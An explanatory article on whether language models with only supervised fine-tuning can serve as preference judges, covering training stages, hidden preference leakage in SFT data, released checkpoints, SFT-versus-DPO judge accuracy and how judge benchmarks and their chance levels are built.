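# Using instruction-tuned language models as preference judges without preference training

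## What a preference judge is and how language models are trained

A preference judge is a system that reads a prompt and two or more responses and picks the response that people would prefer. Developers use preference judges to compare language models, filter training data and produce the signal that trains new models. The judge can be a person, but very often it is a language model.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of the kind of pair a judge has to compare. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One response tells them that they will be fine, and that they should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick practice run, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting. The advice is nearly the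 same and neither response contains an error. Most people would probably pick the warmer one, though someone in a hurry might not. Other pairs depend less on taste. Lambert also gives two responses to a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Only one follows the instruction, which a judge can verify by checking first letters.

A language model can learn to follow instructions without any data on which of two responses people prefer. Such a model can usually pick the better response more often than chance, but less often than a model with preference training. Both margins depend heavily on whether the user asks for the verdict in words, reads off the probability of a single word such as "Yes", or compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two responses. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which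 the judge ranks the response labelled as better above the other. Many published figures for "untrained" judges come from released chat models that did have preference training, so interpreting a score requires knowing the judge's training history.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) describes the objective as maximising the log-likelihood of each token given the earlier ones. The pretrained model can continue text but does little else reliably. Lambert shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues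 with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the Gregorian calendar.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this into something that answers. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training maximises

log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

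This is the pretraining objective on different data, except that the sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users will ask. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the sum of their natural logs is about −1.02, and training pushes it up towards zero.

The formula has no term for bad answers and does not compare one answer with another. Because the probabilities at each position must add up to one, raising the probability of the example's token lowers the combined probability of the alternatives. This happens regardless of their quality, so a different good answer loses probability in the same way as a poor one.

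Preference information can still enter SFT data through the choice of examples. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples, using only the answers that human annotators had ranked highest. Human comparisons therefore determined what the model imitated, but the training data left out the ranks and the lower-ranked answers, so SFT data of this kind is weak preference data at most.

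### What preference training adds

Preference data consists of prompts with two or more responses and a label for which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern for most later work. After the models went through SFT on about 13,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so rankings are an efficient way to get many comparisons.

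With these pairs they trained a reward model, a language model that gives each response a single number, higher for better responses. They built it from the SFT model by removing the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and training the model to output a score instead. The scores acquire their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

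Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If a reward model gives the warm reply to the panicking user 1.5 and the blunt reply 0.5, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the warm reply. The training loss for a pair is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. If the labeller chose the warm reply, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeller chose the blunt one, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Adding ten to both scores changes no prediction because only their difference matters, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

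A reward model can serve as a judge without modification, but Ouyang and colleagues built theirs to train the language model further. The SFT model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The labellers' comparisons therefore influence a chat model trained this way, even though it does not output a score.

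Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model by training the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Each response's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference copy, multiplied by a constant. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training widens the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. A model trained with DPO has therefore learned from comparisons, as a reward model has.

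According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one specific answer, while preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is right. In that stage the model learns from failures as well as successes, but no preference labels are needed.

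The word "judge" covers models at several of these points. A prompted judge is a language model given written instructions to evaluate responses, with no training for the task. A trained judge has been trained further to write verdicts or scores that match preference labels. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) built one such judge, Con-J, from the released chat model Qwen2-7B-Instruct in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*. They sampled eight written judgments for each labelled pair, used the label to sort them into right and wrong, and trained the model on them with DPO. A judge's name seldom shows whether its starting model was instruction-only.

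### Why anyone wants a judge without preference training

Cost is the most common reason to use a language model instead of people to judge preferences. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a verdict from a strong language model costs less than one cent. What he describes as a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000, with data delivered over six weeks, and teams often discard much of the early data. These figures favour automatic judges in general, but price alone is no reason to choose an instruction-only model, because a released chat model with preference training is just as cheap to use.

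Flexibility is a better argument, though also a shared one, because a prompted judge's criteria are in its prompt. Yuan and colleagues used a five-point scale that adds a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and someone who cares more about brevity can rewrite it in a minute. Changing what a reward model favours normally requires new labels and another training run. A reward model also picks up accidental patterns in its data. Ye and colleagues point out that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are long, the model will probably come to favour long answers. Prompted judges have biases too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and labels from language models the reverse. Bias is harder to average away than noise because the errors are consistent.

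One reason to use a judge applies specifically to models without preference training. A developer with a pretrained model and some example answers, but no preference labels, would like the model to produce the first labels itself. Yuan and colleagues tried something close to this. Their fine-tuned Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times. They paired the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, and used 3,964 such pairs for a round of DPO. GPT-4 then compared the models from before and after this round on 256 test prompts. It preferred the later model's response 55.5% of the time and the earlier model's 11.7%, and the rest were ties. Training on random labels seems unlikely to have produced this result.

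The judge in that first round had trained on 1,630 worked examples of evaluation as well as the 3,200 ordinary examples, so it was not strictly instruction-only. An instruction-only model wrote the evaluation examples, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. Human preferences therefore helped select the judge's training data. Yuan and colleagues describe the extra examples as helpful but "not strictly necessary". The claim that an instruction-only judge can work without them needs its own evidence.

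### Two expectations about what such a judge can do

Yuan and colleagues treat evaluating responses as another instruction-following task. On this view, a model that can summarise an article on request can also say which of two summaries is better, since both are plain-language requests about a text it has been given. Two of Lambert's observations make this more plausible. He notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one. He also describes light fine-tuning as drawing out abilities gained in pretraining, in which case SFT need not teach judgment and only has to make the model respond to the question. If this is right, the model's accuracy as a judge should be well above chance and rise as models get better at following instructions, and preference training should add fairly little.

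On the other hand, SFT trains a model only to imitate good answers, not to rank answers, so one might expect it to rank badly. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a version of this on models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Using datasets of better and worse responses, they trained one set of models to imitate the better response in each pair and another on both responses with the Bradley-Terry preference loss, log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as ranking two summaries of an article, the preference-trained models did much better, and their advantage tended to grow with size. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a Python function passes its tests, the two sets did about equally well. In their explanation, when quality is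 graded, imitating only the very best examples leaves little training data, while imitating many examples teaches the model to copy mediocre ones.

That result is only limited evidence against instruction-only judges. Askell and colleagues ranked responses by the average log probability per token that the imitation models assigned to them, instead of asking the models which response was better. A model could do poorly on that measure and still give a sensible verdict when asked in words. The models are also from 2021 and far weaker than current ones. However, Lambert reported in 2026 that judges that write out their verdicts still tend to trail reward models on tests designed for reward models, so the general pattern has held up.

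Ye and colleagues raise the same doubt about training a model on judgments. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some pairs, and swapping the numbers makes it correct for others. A model that imitates correct judgments can learn their shared wording without learning to tell which answer is better. In their experiments, a version of Con-J that only imitated correct judgments did worse than one that also learned from incorrect ones. If SFT on actual verdicts has this weakness, there is little reason to expect SFT on recipes and emails to do better.

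The argument from the SFT formula is sound for SFT itself, but it ignores pretraining, where the model may already have learned a great deal about quality. The argument from instruction following assumes that the instruction determines the answer. This is true for the goldfish poem but not for the panicking user, where the label records what particular people happened to like. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and those labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Still, the labellers shared much of their taste. Reward models trained on some of them were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the others' choices than at predicting the choices of the people they had learned from. How much of that shared taste a model can learn from ordinary text, without any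 labelled pairs, is an empirical question.

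## Choosing a model that has had no preference training

A model's name is a poor guide to whether it has had preference training. "Instruct" means that a model follows instructions, and developers use the word for models at several stages of training. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, sorts 21 released checkpoints (saved copies of a model from one point in training) by stage. It classifies DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct as an SFT model and SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct as a DPO model. The Allen Institute for AI uses "Instruct" for three successive stages of one model: Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO and the finished Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Anyone who wants the SFT model but leaves off the suffix will get the finished one.

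The label "base" is also unreliable. It can mean a pretrained model, but papers on judges often use it for whatever model the tested method is applied to. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of language models as judges, includes a model with DPO training among its "base LLMs". *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "base model" for a checkpoint that has already had SFT.

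For the models that most often appear as "untrained" judges, the developers' own accounts of training give a clearer answer.

| Model | Training after SFT | Instruction-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | Reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO | No |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | DPO, over several rounds | No |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | DPO, then reinforcement learning with a reward model | No |
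| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | Reinforcement learning, partly with reward models | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | None described | Probably |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and v0.3 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | DPO, then reinforcement learning | No |

Llama 3.1 Instruct and Qwen2.5 Instruct have both had preference training, so a paper that calls either one an untrained judge can only mean that nobody trained it to judge. Newer models also need to be checked for preference training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemma-4-31B as its main judge and lists its training only as "instruct", which leaves open whether it included preference training. If a developer gives no details, it is safer to assume that a chat model has had preference training, because most documented chat models have.

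A model trained with reinforcement learning has not necessarily learned from preferences, because its rewards may have been verifiable. But if a reward model or another language model scored its open-ended answers, the trained model learned preferences from those scores. A reader can therefore check the training report for what produced the reward.

### Checkpoints that stop after SFT

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers seldom release their intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute is the main exception, and a few other developers have released at least an SFT checkpoint. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) names most of the checkpoints below. The checkpoints used in that paper were downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in September and October 2026, and none required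 the developer's permission.

| SFT checkpoint | What it learned from | Later stages released |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Public instruction data, including synthetic answers | DPO, final |
| OLMo 2 SFT (1B, 7B, 13B, 32B) | Versions of the Tülu 3 mixture | DPO, final |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | The Dolci-Instruct-SFT dataset | DPO, final |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT | The developer's SFT data | DPO, final |
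| Tülu 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | A mixture of instruction datasets | DPO |
| mistral-7b-sft-beta | The UltraChat dialogues | DPO (Zephyr-7B-beta) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-sft-only | The developer's SFT data | DPO (SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct) |

Tülu 3 is a recipe that the Allen Institute first applied to Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. The 8B SFT checkpoint is useful for comparisons because it starts from the same pretrained model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose own SFT checkpoint Meta has not released. The same recipe produced the chat versions of OLMo 2. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers selected the best existing instruction datasets and added synthetic examples, varying the prompts by writing them for many invented personas. They made one mixture for the 7B and 13B models and a slightly modified one for the 1B and 32B models.

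The data for Olmo 3 is also public, so other researchers can repeat the SFT stage. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what a model was trained on, did this with the pretrained 7B model, using two passes over Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a learning rate of 0.00008 and sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. Someone who finds unsuitable examples in an SFT dataset can remove them and repeat the stage.

Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT is the obvious first choice for a new test of an instruction-only judge because it is the largest of the recent models in the table. Tülu 3 8B SFT is better for comparison with the many published results on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both meet the definition of an instruction-only model, but that definition covers only the training method, so the training examples can still contain information about what people prefer.

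### How preferences get into SFT data

Labellers' preferences most commonly reach an SFT model through its example answers. Developers often use a strong chat model to write these, and that model usually had preference training. Its answers reflect what its labellers liked, such as a certain length, tone or layout, and a model that imitates them picks up some of these preferences. For example, ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat dialogues in Zephyr's SFT data, and chat models such as GPT-4o wrote the synthetic part of the Tülu 3 mixture. You can check for this by finding out which model, if any, wrote the answers in each component of the mixture. Words such as "synthetic", "distilled" and "generated with" in a dataset's description are the usual signs. Very few current SFT checkpoints would pass a strict version of this test, and one that did would probably be a weaker model.

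Preferences can also enter the training data through the selection of answers, as they did through human rankings in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A reward model can also select the answers. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, a model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model is fine-tuned on the best. Meta used this method for Llama 3.1. If the reward model picks one answer out of 16, the training data reflects its preference for that answer over the other 15, even though they never appear in the data.

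This kind of selection is easy to miss because the training stage really is SFT. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a preference dataset that could be used this way. For each prompt, four models wrote answers, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average was labelled preferred, and a random lower-rated answer was labelled rejected. The developers used these pairs for DPO. If they had instead fine-tuned on only the preferred answers, they could truthfully have called the result an SFT model. Signs of such selection are the terms "best-of-n", "rejection sampling" or "quality filtering" in a model's report, and columns called "chosen" or "score" in its dataset.

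Both kinds of leakage are probably much weaker than training on comparisons. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a test on the reasoning version of that model, using pairs in which the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. DPO on the pairs improved the SFT model, while more SFT on the preferred answers alone made it worse on every task in the evaluation. The developers suspect that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. If so, the useful information was in the contrast between the two answers in each pair. They measured general ability, not judging, so this is only indirect evidence.

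A more serious problem arises when the instruction mixture includes evaluation tasks. An example might contain a question, two answers, an instruction to pick the better one, and the target "Answer 2". If the target comes from a preference label, the example is preference data formatted as an instruction. The evaluation examples in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* were similar, except that the task was to give a score.

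Preference training can greatly change how often a judge agrees with human labels. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B agreed with the labels on 62.1% of pairs, while OffsetBias, a judge fine-tuned from it, agreed on 80.7%. But Prometheus 2, another fine-tuned judge, agreed less often than the Mixtral model it started from (65.2% versus 70.3%).

Searching the SFT data for phrases such as "which response is better", "Response A", "rate the following" and "on a scale of 1 to" will find most evaluation tasks. Some matches will be harmless, so it helps to read a sample. For example, learning to rate film reviews as positive or negative doesn't teach a model which chatbot answers people like. If the data does contain preference verdicts, researchers can either remove them and repeat the SFT stage or describe the model as a trained judge.

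### What comparing base and instruct models can show

Many developers release only a pretrained model and a finished chat model, so researchers often compare those two. Spangher and colleagues did this in a careful October 2026 study of how much of people's preferences a judge can capture by scoring texts against written criteria. To see whether post-training (everything after pretraining) affects the result, they compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. They used the models' scores to predict whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper, whether a US agency responded to a public comment on a proposed rule, and whether a story on Reddit got many upvotes.

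Each model scored every text on 24 criteria, rather than choosing between two texts, and a separate classifier trained on the real outcomes combined the scores into a prediction. The metric is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the good outcome gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen text without it. An uninformed judge would get 0.5. AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two texts need not answer the same prompt and the classifier sets the weight of each criterion. A high AUC therefore shows that a model's scores contain useful information, but not that the model would pick the right text if asked.

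Prompts that suit an instruct model may not suit a base model, so the researchers optimised the instructions for each judge separately, without using any outcome labels. A language model proposed a new wording for a criterion, and the judge scored 80 texts with it. Another model then saw only the 12 highest-scoring and 12 lowest-scoring texts and guessed the criterion. The judge scored the texts again using that guess. The researchers considered the wording good if the two sets of scores ranked the other 56 texts similarly. After three rounds, they kept the best wording for each criterion.

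| Model | Task | Base AUC | Instruct AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Peer review | 0.568 | 0.668 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Response to comment | 0.596 | 0.653 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Story upvotes | 0.573 | 0.646 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peer review | 0.570 | 0.632 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Response to comment | 0.638 | 0.691 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Story upvotes | 0.601 | 0.592 | −0.01 |

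The study's text gives the last difference as 0.00. These gains are modest. Better instructions alone raised Gemma-4-31B's AUC on peer review from 0.642 to 0.694, about as much as post-training added for Llama.

Spangher and colleagues do not interpret the differences as effects of post-training on taste, because the base models could barely do the task. They tested this by mixing real texts with texts made of shuffled words. With the original instructions, Gemma's base version did not reliably score the real texts higher on any of the three tasks, while the instruct version did on all three. Llama's base version gave only 0 or 10 when it wrote out its scores, so the researchers instead calculated an average score from the probabilities of the possible first tokens. They conclude that post-training turns the model into a usable judge and may also teach it about the field, and that comparisons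 at this scale cannot separate these two effects.

The same difficulty applies to separating SFT from preference training. Both instruct models had both, so the difference has two parts:

instruct − base = (SFT − base) + (instruct − SFT)

Gemma gained 0.10 on peer review from SFT and the later training stages combined. SFT could have added 0.12 and the later stages removed 0.02, for example, or SFT could have added 0.03 and the later stages 0.07. We would need a score for the SFT checkpoint to tell which. For Llama, Tülu 3 8B SFT would be a reasonable substitute for that checkpoint, though its training data differs from Meta's.

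### Comparing SFT and DPO versions of the same model

Liu and colleagues' 2024 tests of 38 language models as prompted judges allow a direct comparison because they included Tülu 2 with and without DPO at three sizes. At each size, the two versions share a pretrained model and an SFT stage. According to *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which introduced the models, the DPO stage used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by a language model.

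The judges compared 1,030 pairs of answers from four datasets with human labels. Each judge received every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average over the two orders, so chance level is 50%. The table shows each judge's accuracy with a simple prompt that asks which answer is better, and its average accuracy over 15 ways of asking.

| Tülu 2 size | Simple prompt, SFT | Simple prompt, SFT + DPO | 15 methods, SFT | 15 methods, SFT + DPO |
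|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% | 54.1% |
| 13B | 57.8% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| 70B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 69.2% | 70.1% |

DPO added between 0 and 3 percentage points to average accuracy. The largest gain, for the 7B model with the simple prompt, is doubtful because it came mostly from a 10.5-point improvement on one dataset of only 100 pairs, where the standard error of each accuracy could be as high as 5 points. The model's average gain on the other three datasets was 0.3 points. Size mattered far more, with the SFT model's accuracy rising by 19.5 points between 7B and 70B. Capability is therefore the first concern when choosing an instruction-only judge, because a small model may perform at chance with or without preference training.

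This is the best available evidence, but it covers only one family of models, from 2023, and one preference dataset, UltraFeedback. Longer or more varied preference training might have a larger effect. Tülu 2's SFT data also included answers from GPT-4, so both versions may have absorbed some preferences before DPO began, which could have narrowed the difference between them.

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on a recent model by prompting its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints as judges and measuring pairwise accuracy. Two 2026 studies come close. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four stages of Olmo 3 on evaluating sources. The model's score for distinguishing coherent from incoherent descriptions of a source's methods was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two versions of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference training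 therefore did not improve this kind of judgment, although the paper describes a steady improvement across the stages. Sensitivity to made-up statistics stayed close to zero throughout.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Zephyr to judge which of two stories was more creative. It measured whether they preferred the more predictable story (a negative score) or the less predictable one (a positive score), not whether they were right. OLMo 2 scored −0.096 before post-training, −0.058 after SFT, −0.051 after DPO and −0.054 in the final model, so almost all of the change came with SFT. Zephyr's scores were positive, at 0.052 after SFT and 0.120 after DPO, but only the DPO score was clearly different from zero. The two families had similar training stages but different results, which is a reason not to generalise from Tülu 2 alone.

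Researchers have also trained reward models from the different stages of Tülu 3, but that tests the stages as starting points for further training, not as judges.

A new test would take little work, since the checkpoints are public and only need to be run on an existing benchmark. But each training stage builds on the one before, so comparing the final Olmo 3 model with the DPO model would only show the effect of reinforcement learning after DPO. The effect might be different in a model without DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) handles this by starting DPO and reinforcement learning separately from the same kind of SFT checkpoint and also running them in both orders, a design that would work for judges too.

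### Checking a claim about an "untrained" judge

1. Find the exact checkpoint, including its version number and any suffix. "Llama 3.1 8B" could be a pretrained model, Meta's chat model or one of several fine-tuned versions.
2. Work out what "untrained" refers to. It often means no training as a judge, which says nothing about preference training.
3. Search the developer's training report for DPO, RLHF, PPO, GRPO, "reward model" and "rejection sampling". If there is no report, treat the model's history as unknown.
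4. Do not accept "no human preference data" as equivalent to "no preference data". The labels for Tülu 3's DPO stage came from GPT-4o.
5. If the model is SFT-only, find out who wrote the example answers, how the developers selected them and whether any of the tasks ask for a verdict on a response.
6. Look at what the judge is up against. To measure the effect of preference training, the other model should have the same pretrained model and the same SFT stage.

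## Choosing a benchmark and working out the chance level

A benchmark for preference judges consists of prompts with two or more responses each, labels for the better responses, and a rule that turns the judge's choices into a score. Depending on the benchmark, the labels may record website users' votes or whether a piece of code passed its tests. An accuracy of 40% can be worse than guessing or well above it, depending on the scoring rule. To interpret a score, readers therefore need to know what the labels record and what score an uninformed judge would get.

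### What a label can mean

Some labels record people's votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the response they prefer. A vote may reflect accuracy, tone, length or layout, and the data does not separate these. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has a second part whose labels record which response is correct.

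Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used only correctness labels in *JudgeBench* because they expected ordinary annotators to misjudge hard problems and to favour answers that are long or sound plausible. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also tests mainly for correctness, but it varies the style of the responses.

A label can also record which response follows the instruction. LLMBar, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), aims to do this, as does the newer benchmark described in *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Following the instruction is different from being correct. Tan and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the capital of Spain. The response "1+1=2" is true and "Barcelona" is false, but "Barcelona" is better because it at least tries to answer. They propose that a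 judge should check first whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. This order is sensible, but people voting on a website don't have to follow it.

RewardBench, introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), mixes these kinds of label, and a judge can score well on one kind and poorly on another. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a chat model trained with DPO and scored from its token probabilities, got 90.4% on the reasoning pairs but 42.9% on older datasets of human preferences. A good score on correctness is therefore weak evidence that a judge can predict human preferences.

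Some evidence points the other way. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 17 reward models on several benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 between their benchmark, which mostly tests objective quality, and the PPE votes. But three of the 17 models were deliberately bad, and one of those scored 6%. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.5.

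### How the benchmarks are built

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 pairs, plus older test sets | Existing datasets, known errors and human checks | Pairwise accuracy, averaged over sections |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865 prompts, most with four responses | Programs, people and language models, depending on the domain | Share of prompts where the judge picks the one right response, averaged over domains |
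| RM-Bench (2024) | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Answer keys, code tests and human checks | Pairwise accuracy, ties wrong |
| JudgeBench (2024) | 350 pairs | Answer keys and code tests | Position-consistent accuracy |
| PPE, votes (2024) | 16,038 pairs | Votes by 6,120 people | Pairwise accuracy, leaving out tied votes |
| PPE, correctness (2024) | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Answer keys and programs | Pairwise accuracy on five pairs per prompt, among other measures |
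| LLMBar (2023) | 419 pairs | The researchers' own judgment | Pairwise accuracy over both orders |
| IF-RewardBench (2026) | 842 instructions, 9,145 pairs | Trained annotators and scripts | Rank correlation |

RewardBench's Chat section is easy by design. In many of its pairs, a strong model such as GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better response and a much weaker one such as Alpaca 7B wrote the other. The Chat Hard section has 456 pairs, including all 419 from LLMBar, so citing both RewardBench and LLMBar partly counts the same evidence twice.

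The final RewardBench score averages the section scores, so it differs from the accuracy over all pairs. Reasoning makes up 48% of the 2,985 pairs but counts the same as Chat, which makes up 12%. The older human-preference test sets form a fifth section with half the weight of each of the others. Some researchers drop that section. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of written guidance for judges, uses only the other four and sets aside 100 cases from each to develop its method, so its scores are not comparable with the original leaderboard.

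RewardBench 2 gives the judge one right response and three wrong ones in five of its six domains. Each domain has its own source of labels:

- **Factuality** (475 prompts): GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers kept a prompt only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the same response as most accurate. This removed about 30% of the prompts.
- **Precise instruction following** (160): a program checks a constraint such as avoiding the letter u.
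- **Math** (183): the most common answer among several models served as the answer key, and the researchers then checked every example by hand.
- **Safety** (450): GPT-4o applied written rubrics, again with a manual check of every example.
- **Focus** (495): the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt.
- **Ties** (102): the prompt has several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow.

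The Factuality labels have a drawback for testing instruction-only judges because they depend on GPT-4o and Claude, which both had preference training. A judge that detected an error both models had missed would be marked wrong.

RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot a small error despite differences in style. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model based on Llama 3 8B scored them 4.48 and 4.47, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, right and wrong, and then rewrote them so that each has a concise version, a detailed one and a detailed one with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three of them ("normal" accuracy), the right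 response has the more elaborate style in three ("easy"), and the wrong response does in three ("hard"). A judge that ignores content, always picks the more elaborate response and guesses when the styles match would get 100% on easy, 0% on hard and 50% overall. Random guessing also gets 50% overall, so the hard score is a better test for this bias than the average.

For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The pairs cover college-level knowledge (154 pairs), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). Because one model wrote both responses, style offers few clues, and a judge more or less has to solve the problem. Models were about as accurate at judging the pairs as at answering the questions directly. The method also puts the model that wrote the responses at a disadvantage.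 When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them instead, its accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%.

The correctness part of PPE works in a similar way, with four models each writing 32 responses to a prompt. Frick and colleagues generally kept prompts where between 10% and 90% of the responses were right. Using the models' own mistakes avoids the risk that errors inserted on purpose, as in some other benchmarks, look different from natural ones.

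Of LLMBar's 419 pairs, 319 are adversarial. In the largest adversarial subset, a weaker model answered the real instruction and a stronger source answered a similar but different one, so the wrong response is often more polished. Zeng and colleagues then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. Judges that resemble ChatGPT will therefore tend to score below 50% on the adversarial pairs, even if the scoring code is correct. Zeng and colleagues took the other 100 pairs from ordinary preference datasets, removing or editing those without a clear winner.

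In IF-RewardBench, the judge ranks several responses to the same instruction. Annotators marked each response against a checklist of constraints. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. A resulting pair was kept only if two further annotators agreed on it, which left 71% of the pairs. The score is Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. Without ties, a correlation τ corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of (1 + τ) / 2. Random ranking gives a correlation of 0, or 50% accuracy. People who had not worked on the labels scored 0.755, or about 88% accuracy, when marking responses against the checklists.

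All of these benchmarks assume that, for a given prompt, one response is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies the prompt. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses in different styles and a separate prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, a prompt asking for a precise legal definition suits the short, formal response, and a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers suits the casual one. If the reason for wanting a prompted judge is that its criteria are easy to change, *RMGAP* is a useful addition. However, language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality control, and people inspected only a 20% sample.

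### Chance levels with and without ties

If a judge has to pick the best response, random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with two responses and 25% with four. The calculation changes when the judge scores each response separately, because two responses can get the same score.

Suppose an uninformed judge gives each response a random whole number from 1 to 5, and the benchmark counts a tie as wrong, as RM-Bench and RMGAP do. The two scores match one time in five. In the remaining 80% of cases the better response has the higher score half the time, so chance level is 40%. If the judge uses the possible scores with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the general formula is

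chance = (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)) / 2

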